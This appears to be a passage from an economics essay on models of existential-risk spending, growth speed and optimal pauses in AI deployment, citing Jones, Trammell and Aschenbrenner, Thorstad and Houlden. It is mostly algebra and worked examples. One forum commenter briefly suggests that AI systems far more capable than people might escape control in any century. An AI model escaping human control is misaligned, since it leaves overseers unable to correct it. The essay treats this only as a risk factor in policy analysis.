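The optimal budget depends on the removable part of the risk, φD₀, but not on the floor, (1 − φ)D₀. A society that faces a 5 percent risk and can remove a fifth of it should therefore spend the same amount as one that faces a 1 percent risk and can remove all of it.

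The next table shows how the best budget changes with φ and ξ. The spending shares are Jones's results for a risk of 1 percent. Because he counts the cost of only one year out of ten, they are the right shares for a risk of 10 percent instead. The last column includes every year's cost and follows from the condition above.

| Case | Spending, share of GDP per year | Removable risk removed | Total risk removed | Lowest starting risk that justifies any spending |
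|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (φ = 0.5, ξ = 0.5) | 15.8% | 67% | 33% | 2.4% |
| Less risk removable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9% | 33% | 7% | 5.9% |
| More risk removable (φ = 0.8) | 20.8% | 76% | 61% | 1.5% |
| Spending less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 15% | 7% | 7.3% |
| Spending more effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 87% | 43% | 1.0% |

The more risk money can remove, the more the planner spends. The budget is smaller than the baseline both when spending works badly and when it works very well. If it works badly, each dollar buys so little safety that the planner soon prefers consumption. If it works very well, 12.5 percent of GDP already removes 87 percent of the removable risk, so further spending can add little. With the other inputs unchanged, the budget peaks at 15.9 percent of GDP when effectiveness (ξ) is about 0.47, which is almost exactly Jones's baseline value.

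### When to spend nothing

With no spending, the left side of the condition equals 1. The planner therefore spends nothing if

a · φ · D₀ · V < 1

For a 1 percent risk and Jones's other baseline values, this product is 0.42, so the best budget is zero. In Jones's own version, the product is ten times as large, about 4.2, which he approximates as 3. He notes that spending would stop being worthwhile if the removable share or the effectiveness were a fifth as large, or if the risk were a tenth as large.

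Greater effectiveness (a higher ξ) always lowers the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile, even where it shrinks the budget. A society should start spending when the risk reaches 1 percent if ξ = 0.8, but should wait until the risk exceeds 7 percent if ξ = 0.2.

In Jones's model, the planner may spend nothing even when the risk is large, because the first dollar removes too little of it to be worth the lost consumption. With Jones's baseline values, the planner spends nothing against a risk of 0.2 percent, which amounts to 16 million expected deaths worldwide. Once every year's cost is counted, the planner spends nothing even at 2 percent. Gilson (2026), reporting on an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, therefore goes too far in describing the risk in some of Jones's zero-spending simulations as negligible.

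### How much the first dollars buy

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula multiplies the hazard rate by x^β, where x is the share of potential consumption that people still consume. The formula also has diminishing returns, but enough spending can bring the hazard rate arbitrarily close to zero. The next table compares how much risk society would remove by giving up various shares of consumption for ten years. It includes Jones's baseline, the β of 2 from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and a β of 87, which they derive in an appendix.

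| Share given up | Jones's baseline | β = 2 | β = 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 19% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 48% | 75% | effectively all |
| 90% | 50% | 99% | effectively all |

Small budgets work slightly better in Jones's baseline than with a β of 2, but large budgets soon run into the floor.

The figure of 87 comes from Shulman and Thornley's estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen measures would lower a risk of 1.85 percent a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is a cut of 5.4 percent, which multiplies the risk by 0.946. World consumption is about $72.5 trillion a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let it grow by 2 percent a year and discount it at 5 percent, which makes ten years of it worth about $626 trillion today. The programme would cost 0.064 percent of that, so x is 0.99936, and

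β > ln(0.946) / ln(0.99936) ≈ 87

If this held across the whole range, existential safety would be cheap. If β were 87 in the simulation, the planner would give up about 3.5 percent of consumption today and lower the hazard rate by about 95 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the calculation gives no reason to believe in a constant elasticity, and they use it only to support the assumption that safety spending has diminishing returns. If every dollar worked as well as the first $400 billion, giving up 1.2 percent of consumption would remove all the risk. Risk cannot fall below zero, so returns must diminish at some point. They write that this argument holds if the estimate is right to within three orders of magnitude. But by their own figures, it fails if Shulman and Thornley have overstated the effect by a factor of more than about 85, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

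The value of β is also uncertain because it depends on the figure of 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley support only with a thought experiment. Their preferred guess of 0.5 points would raise β to about 490. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also apply the figure to existential catastrophe, whereas Shulman and Thornley estimate it for disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. Early detection of a pathogen might prevent many disasters of that size but few existential catastrophes.

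Even a perfect estimate of this kind would cover only the effect of the first dollars spent. Most of the spending Shulman and Thornley consider goes to pandemic defences, and engineered pandemics make up about a sixth of the risk they consider. A programme could remove much of that sixth cheaply, after which further reductions would be expensive. The estimate is therefore compatible with a high level of risk that spending cannot remove, and it is not evidence that β exceeds α, the assumption on which long-run survival depends.

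The effectiveness of the first dollars spent on safety affects whether any spending is worthwhile. In Jones's baseline, the first 1 percent of consumption spent on safety works as though β were about 3.5, and a planner who cares only about people alive today spends nothing on a risk below 2.4 percent. If the first dollars work as well as a β of 87 implies, some spending is worthwhile at any risk above about 0.1 percent. Much of the disagreement over whether self-interest justifies a safety budget comes from the 25-fold difference between these two guesses.

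### A floor that never goes away

Jones's danger comes once, so society faces his floor only once. If the hazard rate has a floor, society faces it every year.

Such a floor could arise when safeguards share a weakness. Suppose each of a society's ten safeguards fails half the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together about once in a thousand times. If a common fault also defeats all of them once in a hundred times, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 percent, and an eleventh safeguard lowers it by only 0.05 points. However many safeguards the society adds, the hazard cannot fall below 1 percent of its original level.

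A permanent floor on annual risk, like any constant hazard, drives the chance of survival toward zero over time. A floor of 0.01 percent a year leaves at most a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the chance of surviving indefinitely is 65 percent. Adding a hazard of 0.01 percent a year that spending cannot reduce would make little difference for centuries, because the reducible hazard would remain larger for roughly the next 700 years. But the chance of surviving 10,000 years would fall to 24 percent, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would fall to zero, so their condition for survival, that γ exceeds 1, would no longer be enough.

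The planner would hardly react. The floor would in effect raise the discount rate from 2 to 2.01 percent, and the hazard that policy controls would settle only about 0.4 percent higher. Someone who discounts less would see a much greater loss. The next table gives the value of the future in years of today's welfare, assuming welfare stays constant and the floor is the only risk.

| Discount rate | No floor | Floor of 0.01% a year | Floor of 0.1% a year |
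|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 49.8 | 47.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 909 | 500 |
| 0 | unlimited | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A floor also lowers the value of removing other risks, because it shortens the expected future. Averting a one-time risk of 1 percent is worth 1 percent of the figure in the table. For a person who doesn't discount, that is 100 years of welfare with the lower floor and 10 years with the higher one.

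Reducing one risk is worth even less if the other risk also recurs. According to a summary of David Thorstad's paper *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, an influential estimate of the benefits of biosecurity went wrong by leaving out every other danger. Suppose that engineered pandemics carry a risk of 3 percent a century, that a policy permanently lowers this by one hundredth, to 2.97 percent, and that future years are not discounted. The policy would add 34 years to humanity's expected future if pandemics were the only danger, but only one year if other dangers added 14 percent a century.

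### Natural risk

Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes already set a small, permanent floor on existential risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the upper limit of this natural risk at one in 870,000 a year, based on the long record of natural catastrophes and on how long mammal species typically last. At that limit, humanity would have a 99 percent chance of surviving natural hazards for 10,000 years and a 32 percent chance of surviving them for a million years.

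Trammell and Aschenbrenner count natural risk as part of the discount rate ρ, which doesn't distort the planner's policy. They ignore the possibility that technology could reduce natural risk, for example by deflecting asteroids, and point out that including it would strengthen their case for growth.

Treating a human-made floor the same way, by moving it into ρ, would keep the planner's choices correct but leave the floor out of the calculated chance of survival. Their general results, which cover many hazard functions besides the constant-elasticity one, assume that the human-made hazard goes to zero as society approaches giving up all consumption for safety. A floor of 0.01 percent a year is 87 times the upper limit for natural risk, and the models give no reason to expect that human-made risk can fall below it.

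### What it is worth to cut one century's risk

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what reducing risk is worth if the risk never falls. His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, has three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, every century carries the same risk D, and nothing has value after a catastrophe. With one century's value as the unit, the expected value of the future is

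(1 − D) + (1 − D)² + (1 − D)³ + … = (1 − D)/D

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth 4 centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f · D. Survival is worth the current century plus the future that follows it, which together come to 1/D. The gain is

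f · D · (1/D) = f

An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f times the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Halving the risk adds half a century of value, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. When the risk is higher, the action removes more of it, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel. Eliminating all of this century's risk therefore adds only one century of value.

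Thorstad directs this result at people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Measuring the reduction in percentage points weakens their position further. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2 percent, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 percent.

Permanent reductions in risk help less than one might expect. Cutting the risk in every century by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, adds 0.56 centuries, while cutting it by nine-tenths adds 45. Reducing risk can be worth more if later centuries are more valuable. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when the risk is 20 percent and 50 centuries when it is 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of the number, the gains are 4.5 and about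 50,000 centuries. When γ is above 1, higher consumption can't produce such growth in value because each person's welfare has a ceiling, so the growth would have to come mainly from larger populations or longer lives.

### Replies to the constant-risk result

Thorstad's algebra is sound, so the dispute is about whether risk stays high. Suppose that this century's risk is D₁ and every later century's risk is D₂. Surviving the present century is then worth 1/D₂, and cutting its risk by a fraction f is worth

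f · D₁/D₂

The next table applies this to halving a risk of 20 percent.

| Risk in each later century | Value of halving this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 centuries |
| 2% | 5 centuries |
| 0.1% | 100 centuries |
| Natural risk only, at its upper limit | 870 centuries |

High risk now makes prevention more valuable if later risk is low, and prevention can be extremely valuable if the risk that spending cannot remove is low. Thorstad accepts that prevention would have astronomical value if we were in a time of perils, a period of high risk followed by lasting low risk, but he doubts the arguments that we are in one, including the argument from the Kuznets curve.

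Readers of the EA Forum raised several objections to Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper (2023). Wei Dai asked what could plausibly keep risk at 10 percent a century forever. Dai argued that a civilisation with every important technology would face no surprises from new inventions and could build defences against all the known dangers. Risk would stay high permanently only if some threat had no defence, or a defence so expensive that nobody would pay for it. Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 percent.

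Another commenter, Larks, objected that Thorstad mentions only in a footnote what may be the most common reason for expecting a time of perils, that advanced AI could manage all other risks. The commenter titotal replied that expecting risk to fall permanently to almost zero was wishful thinking, and that an AI that halved a 20 percent risk forever would raise the value of the future only from 4 centuries to 9. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer, suggested that AI could itself keep risk from falling below some level, because systems much more capable than people might escape control in any century.

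In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires more confidence in persistent risk than anyone can have. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that risk stays at 20 percent a century and a 10 percent chance that it drops to 0.1 percent after this century. Halving this century's risk is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 100, or about 10 centuries, which is 20 times Thorstad's figure. Averaging the two risks first, to get 18 percent, would wrongly give only 0.56 centuries, because value depends on one divided by the risk and the low-risk scenario therefore contributes most of the expected value.

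This reply succeeds against anyone nearly certain that risk will stay high, but it changes the argument. In the example, 96 percent of the value comes from a scenario with a 10 percent chance. Bentham's Bulldog goes much further and relies on small chances of futures with 10^52 people or more. One commenter, Arepo, objected that larger promised rewards are usually less likely to materialise. Another, mhendric, pointed out that the case now needs extra premises that many potential funders would reject, including that a technology can remove all other risks.

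This dispute makes little difference to how much the planner in the growth models values reducing risk. At a discount rate of 2 percent, halving an imminent 20 percent risk is worth about 4.5 years of welfare if later risk stays at 20 percent a century, and 5 years if it falls to the natural level.

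## How faster or slower growth changes total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slower growth usually makes long-run survival less likely, at least if the danger comes from technology that already exists. They disagree with the common view among people who worry about existential risk that society should slow down. Their argument is about acceleration, meaning faster movement through the same sequence of technology levels. An acceleration can make the next few decades more dangerous and still lower cumulative risk, which is the hazard rate added up over all time.

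### Adding up risk by technology level

Suppose a society spends 50 years at each of three levels of technology, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 percent a year, and is safe after that. Its cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.025, or 0.225, which leaves about an 80 percent chance of survival. If the society gets through the first level in 25 years instead, its hazard rate triples 25 years sooner. But its cumulative risk falls to 0.2, because it spends less time at the first level and the same time at the other two.

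The general version adds up the hazard over levels of technology A instead of over years. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, a small advance dA takes dA/Ȧ years, so

X = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA

For state risk, the hazard δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. The speed of growth affects total risk only through 1/Ȧ, the time spent at each level, so moving faster through any range of levels lowers the total.

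A temporary acceleration can improve the odds of survival only if cumulative risk is finite without it. If the hazard never falls fast enough, catastrophe is certain either way. A permanent acceleration can sometimes change that. Suppose the hazard is proportional to 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls like 1/t, which is just too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. If A grows with the square of time, the hazard falls like 1/t², and society may survive.

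By contrast, if a temporary boom raised technology to a more dangerous level for a year and technology then returned to its old path, society would face the extra danger without getting through any level sooner.

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the short-term rise in the hazard an "illusion of risky growth". The rise is real, though, and they add that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

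### Why stopping is not safe

If technology stops advancing at a level that carries any state risk, the hazard rate stays above zero forever and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but society would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. After enough repetitions, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

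Growth can take a long time to improve the odds of survival. If technology stopped at today's level in the simulation, civilisation would last about 900 years on average. For roughly the first 270 of those years, the stagnant society would be more likely to have survived than the growing one, because the growing society has to pass through the peak of the Kuznets curve. After that, the growing society would have better odds.

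A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raised a related objection. If risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high, it might be better to stagnate than to grow quickly through the peak. Suppose the hazard today is 0.01 percent a year, and getting past the peak carries a cumulative hazard of 2.3, which leaves a 10 percent chance of survival. Stagnation would then give better odds of survival for the next 23,000 years.

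Growth can still give a longer expected future than stagnation. If only natural risk remains after the peak, at its upper limit of one in 870,000 a year, a 10 percent chance of surviving the peak gives an expected future of 87,000 years, compared with about 9,900 under stagnation. Stagnation gives the longer expected future only if the chance of surviving the peak is below about 1 percent. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries would still prefer stagnation.

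The case for growth also depends on the curvature of utility, γ. With γ at 0.5, a growing civilisation would last only about 200 years once its hazard levelled off. If growth stopped at today's hazard, the civilisation would last several times as long.

### A ten-year leap

Growth has a second benefit through safety policy. If people expect faster growth, the future is worth more to them, so they're willing to pay more to protect it even before they become richer.

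Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out what would happen in their simulation if technology jumped ahead by ten years today. At 2 percent growth, this raises the level of technology by 22 percent. The society skips the next ten years of the hazard curve, over which the hazard would have risen from about 0.1 percent a year. Cumulative risk falls by

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1)/0.02 ≈ 0.011

The chance of surviving indefinitely is multiplied by e^0.011. It rises from 65 percent to about 65.7 percent, a gain of 0.7 percentage points.

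Right after the leap, the hazard rate is 22 percent higher than it would have been without it, and the chance of catastrophe in the next 25 years rises from about 3.4 to 3.9 percent. It takes about a century for the society that leapt ahead to become more likely to have survived than the one that didn't, so nearly everyone alive at the time of the leap would face more risk because of it.

The same leap taken at the peak of the hazard, around year 100, would raise the chance of long-run survival by about 1.1 percentage points, because the years it skipped would be more dangerous. In year 400, it would add only about 0.3 points.

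A permanent change in the growth rate has much larger effects. If growth doubled to 4 percent a year, the society would spend half as long at every level, so cumulative risk would fall by at least half and the chance of survival would rise to at least 81 percent. At 1 percent growth, the chance of survival would be at most 42 percent. These figures are limits because they leave out the planner's response, which strengthens the effect in both directions.

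Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that a permanent rise in the level of technology affects policy and survival much as a proportional cut in the discount rate does. This holds for the safety budget but not for the hazard. In the long run of their simulation, doubling technology at every date lowers the hazard at any given date by about 13 percent, compared with 43 percent for halving the discount rate. Both changes make people willing to spend more on safety, but better technology also increases the danger they have to deal with.

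### Growth that is too slow

Survival can be impossible even if technology never stops advancing. Suppose that technology grows as a power of time, A = t^k, so that its growth rate is k/t and gradually falls towards zero. In the constant-elasticity model, the planner's hazard rate eventually falls like

A^(−(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1))

With the simulation's elasticities (α = 1 for technology and β = 2 for the share consumed) and γ at 1.5, the exponent is −0.2, so the hazard falls like t^(−k/5). Cumulative risk is finite only if the hazard falls faster than 1/t, which requires

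k > (β + γ − 1)/[(β − α)(γ − 1)] = 2.5/0.5 = 5

The formula printed in the December 2024 paper has α − β in place of β − α, which would make the threshold negative.

Technology must therefore grow faster than the fifth power of time. Growth at exactly the fifth power, which would be 5 percent a year in year 100 and 0.5 percent in year 1,000, would be slightly too slow. The threshold depends heavily on γ. It is the third power if γ is 2 and the twenty-first power if γ is 1.1.

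This condition is hard to meet if growth depends on the number of researchers. In Jones's 2016 model, technology grows like t^(1/(1−φ)) when the number of researchers is constant, where φ measures how much existing technology helps to produce more. Survival would require φ to be above 0.8. If φ is 0.5, technology grows with the square of time, which is far too slow. Eventual catastrophe could therefore be certain in a world whose population stopped growing, even if its technology kept improving forever and it followed the planner's best policy.

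### When development itself is dangerous

All of this concerns state risk. If the danger comes instead from developing new technology, there may be no advantage in getting through it quickly. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, made this point with Nick Bostrom's image of inventions as balls drawn from an urn. One of the balls may be black, an invention that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but doesn't change whether society draws it.

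Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this kind of risk by adding the speed of development to the hazard function:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β

The new exponent, ζ, measures how strongly the yearly hazard responds to the speed of experimentation. Doubling the number of experiments in a year doubles that year's hazard if ζ is 1 and quadruples it if ζ is 2. The hazard could quadruple if new technologies interact badly or if supervisors can't keep track of everything at once.

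Doubling the speed of technological growth also halves the time spent in any range of technology. If the share consumed, x, stays the same, cumulative risk over that range is therefore proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). Faster growth lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. The urn, Jones's 2024 model of AI and his Russian roulette model all correspond to a ζ of 1.

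If all the risk comes from development, stopping completely is the safest choice, because society never runs the remaining experiments. Slowing down only delays them. If ζ is below 1, a society that intends to run them all is safer doing so quickly.

### How policy changes the effect of speed

A planner who is already spending on safety will spend more when faster development raises the hazard. Substituting the new hazard function into the planner's condition, C^(1−γ) = βδV, shows that the share consumed falls with speed:

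x ∝ Ȧ^(−ζ/(β+γ−1))

The yearly hazard then rises by less than it would have without the response:

δ ∝ Ȧ^(ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1))

Dividing by Ȧ, to allow for the shorter time at each level, gives the effect on cumulative risk. Speed lowers the total as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

When β is 2 and γ is 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. The next table uses these values to show how briefly doubling the speed changes the risk of crossing a given range of technology.

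| Exponent on speed, ζ | Change in risk if safety policy stays the same | Change in risk if the planner responds | Cut in consumption while speed is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | −50% | none |
| 0.5 | −29% | −46% | 13% |
| 1 | none | −43% | 24% |
| 2 | +100% | −34% | 43% |

The last column shows how much policy must change for the result to hold. With ζ at 2, doubling the speed of development lowers total risk only because people immediately cut their consumption by 43 percent. Without that cut, the risk would double.

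The higher threshold also applies only after safety spending has begun, around year 100 in the simulation. Before then, a small increase in the hazard doesn't lead the planner to spend anything, so the threshold is still 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore limit their conclusion to accelerations that happen after safety efforts have begun.

A higher γ lowers the threshold, to 3 if γ is 2 and to 2 if γ is 3. Although a higher γ makes the planner more concerned with safety in general, it also makes each further cut in consumption more painful, so the planner responds less to a sudden increase in speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if γ is at most 2 and α is at least −1, speed generally lowers risk whenever long-run survival is possible.

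The model also makes it unusually cheap to protect against many experiments at once, because the same safety spending covers all of them. If society can halve an experiment's risk by halving consumption while the experiment runs, two experiments in a row require two periods of sacrifice, but two at the same time require only one. This assumption is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect a dangerous pathogen from any of several laboratories, but wrong for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and do not offer the model as a thorough study of transition risk.

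### The growth rate with the least risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety.

According to a passage from the same version, quoted by 2PM, faster growth raises transition risk while lowering state risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The best growth rate may then be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

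A simple case shows where the balance lies. Suppose that society faces a state hazard s, which doesn't depend on speed, and a transition hazard b·g^ζ, where g is the growth rate. Safety policy stays the same. The risk of each small proportional advance in technology is

(s + b·g^ζ)/g

If ζ is above 1, total risk is lowest at the growth rate where the state hazard equals (ζ − 1) times the transition hazard. If ζ is 2, the two hazards are equal at that rate. Suppose ζ is 2, growth is now 2 percent a year, and the state hazard is 0.1 percent. If the transition hazard is now 0.025 percent, the safest growth rate is 4 percent. If it is now 0.4 percent, the safest rate is 1 percent, and society is growing too fast. If ζ is 1 or less, faster growth always lowers total risk, so there is no finite best rate.

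Even if the best rate is positive, reaching it could therefore mean slowing down a great deal. 2PM overlooks this when it concludes from the paper that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". Whether society should speed up or slow down depends on how much of today's risk comes from existing technology, how much comes from developing more, and the value of ζ. The model doesn't supply any of these numbers.

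### When safety improves on its own schedule

Acceleration lowers state risk because society faces the same hazard at each level of technology however fast it arrives there. If safety improves with time and not with technology, a faster society reaches each level less well protected. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this removes all chance of survival:

δ = A/(1 + t)²

Suppose technology makes the world more dangerous and safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. If technology follows A = (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

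| Growth exponent k | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stagnation) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

With k at 0.5, technology reaches a level of 4 at t = 15, and by then safety measures have cut the hazard by a factor of 256. With k at 2, technology reaches the same level at t = 1, when safety measures have cut the hazard by a factor of only 4.

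The example also reverses the result about stagnation. A society that stops at A = 1 has the best odds of survival in the table, because it keeps getting safer without further growth.

The units in that example are arbitrary, but the same thing can happen with more familiar numbers. Suppose the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year, technology raises it in proportion to A, and safety measures lower it by 1.5 percent a year regardless of growth. With technology growing at 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is 82 percent. At 1.4 percent growth it is 37 percent, and at 1.5 percent or more it is zero.

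Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the fixed calendar as one extreme and the planner's optimal policy as the other. They conclude that slowing technology can lower cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. But safety might also lag because some of the work can't be hurried, even under a competent government. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* mentions such an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that more people can work in parallel on an unsafe artificial general intelligence (an AI with broadly human-level abilities) than on a safe one, and that the unsafe kind benefits more from extra computing power. If he is right, faster growth would speed up the development of unsafe AI more than that of safe AI.

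### Three different proposals

The acceleration results support faster growth overall, but not faster development of one dangerous technology or less regulation. They assume what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "a perfectly balanced acceleration" of everything that affects the hazard.

Suppose someone invents a way to engineer deadly pathogens in year 20, and a reliable defence follows in year 30. Between those years, the hazard is 1 percent a year. The table shows what happens if research moves twice as fast in both pathogen engineering and defence, or in only one of them.

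| What moves twice as fast | Pathogens | Defence | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | year 20 | year 30 | 0.10 |
| Everything | year 10 | year 15 | 0.05 |
| Pathogens only | year 10 | year 30 | 0.20 |
| Defence only | year 20 | year 15 | 0 |

Speeding up everything halves the risk, speeding up only the dangerous technology doubles it, and speeding up only the defence reduces it the most. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well improve safety more than changing the overall speed of research. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, similarly argues in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that risk worsens when dangerous capabilities grow faster than defences, and that markets tend to push in that direction because the profits from new capabilities are easier to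 capture.

Commentators have nevertheless used the general result to defend faster AI. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, concludes from the December 2024 paper that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". It argues that if reaching safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to danger. Moving faster does reduce the danger from having each system in use, but not the danger from the steps themselves. The argument also assumes that safety work would be as advanced at each step on the five-year schedule as on the 20-year one.

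In the Trammell and Aschenbrenner model, banning a risky production process lowers the share of potential output that people consume but doesn't affect how fast technology advances. Lifting the ban therefore makes people richer and less safe without getting them through any dangerous period sooner. In year 200 of the simulation, the planner lets people consume 29 percent of potential output. Raising that to 50 percent would triple the hazard rate, from 0.11 to 0.33 percent a year. Some real regulations slow research, and removing those could speed up growth, but the effect on risk would depend on which research they had slowed.

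A regulator can also limit the speed of a single technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who doesn't know whether a technology is harmful and a firm that may not bear all the harm it causes. Once the firm has scaled the technology up, nobody can reverse it. They find that the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how much the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This is compatible with the case for faster growth overall, because the technology in their model does no harm at a scale of zero, so waiting only gives up the benefits it might have brought, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from a world that is already dangerous.

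Slowing AI development also adds risk, because existing systems remain dangerous while society waits. In the main scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), development at the usual pace has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and this ongoing danger, called state risk, makes up half of the cumulative hazard. If safety knowledge at each level of capability stayed the same, taking twice as long would double the state risk and raise the chance of catastrophe to 87.5 percent. Taking half as long would lower it to 65 percent.

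A complete pause stops the transition risk while it lasts, but the state risk from existing systems continues. In a related model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), this state risk falls during a pause as safety research adds knowledge. Whether slowing AI makes catastrophe less likely therefore depends on how much safety work gets done in the extra time.

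## Waiting as a way of buying safety

Society can also reduce the risk from a dangerous technology by delaying its deployment while safety research continues. People go without the technology's benefits in the meantime, so delay is a form of safety spending. But the loss can include lives as well as consumption, because some people will die of things the technology would have prevented.

### When another month is worth it

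Let D(t) be the one-time risk of catastrophe if society deploys the technology at date t, and V the value of the future after a successful deployment. Until then, people get welfare w a year and may lose that future at a rate m a year, by dying or through some other catastrophe. The planner should keep waiting while

−D′(t)·V > [ρ(1 − D)V − w] + m(1 − D)V

The left side is the value of the fall in risk. The term in square brackets is the net benefit lost by waiting, which is the loss from postponing the better future minus the welfare people enjoy while they wait. The last term is the hazard they face during that time. All three are yearly amounts, so the monthly amounts are a twelfth as large.

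If safety work lowers D by a constant proportion k a year, the two sides become equal when the risk has fallen to

D* = (ρ + m − w/V)/(k + ρ + m)

Starting from a risk of D₀, that takes ln(D₀/D*)/k years.

Suppose the risk from deployment is 10 percent today and falls at a rate of 20 percent a year. The discount rate is 2 percent, and the hazard during the wait is 0.1 percent a year. A successful deployment would make every later year twice as good as a year today, so V is 2/0.02, or 100 years of today's welfare. In the first month of waiting, the fall in risk is worth 2 months of today's welfare. Delaying the benefits loses 0.8 months and the hazard reduces expected welfare by another 0.09 months, so waiting is worthwhile. The monthly gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the combined losses after three and a half years, when the risk is 5 percent. Waiting that long raises expected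 welfare from 90 to 91.7 years of today's welfare.

The ceiling on utility reduces the loss from waiting. If deployment raised the value of a year by only 17 percent, the gain from infinite consumption when γ is 2, the planner in the example would wait almost nine years and deploy at a risk of 1.7 percent.

### A pause in Jones's model

In *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024), Tom Houlden adds ordinary growth and safety work to Jones's stopping rule for AI.

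Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year makes the AI less attractive, because society can grow without taking the risk. When AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual hazard, and γ is close to 1, the best length of time to use it falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, the planner never uses the AI if the discount rate is below 7 percent.

Houlden then lets society postpone the AI while safety work lowers its annual hazard. In these examples, the AI brings 30 percent growth and, without a pause, has a 1 percent annual hazard. A six-month pause lowers the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The effect on welfare ranges from a loss of around 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent, depending on curvature, the discount rate and how much the hazard falls.

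The best length for a pause is harder to find, because welfare can peak at more than one length. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the original code had stopped at local peaks, and that corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in two cases that the original had missed. In the model with γ = 2, if the hazard falls by 10 percent a year during the pause and the discount rate is 2 percent, the planner should wait about 14 years. The AI is then safe enough to run for six years instead of two and a half, and the total risk of extinction still falls from 2.4 percent to 1.5 percent. The pause raises the AI's net benefit by about 80 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the best pause lasts only two or three years and adds almost nothing to the net benefit.

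Houlden cautions that a pause by itself is unlikely to make AI safer and would have to come with investment in safety work. The model assumes the hazard falls.

### Whose deaths count during the wait

The optimal delay also depends on which losses count while society waits. Gan traces the waiting condition to Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026), two papers that differ widely on which losses to count.

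Binder's planner cares only about the probability that humanity eventually deploys an aligned superintelligence, which then removes all other dangers. Enjoying the benefits sooner has no value in itself, and an individual death doesn't matter unless everybody dies. That leaves only the background hazard of extinction, δ, so the planner should deploy once the risk falls to

D* = δ/(k + δ)

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety work cuts the deployment risk by a tenth each year, waiting lowers total risk until the deployment risk falls to about 1 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, that takes 29 years.

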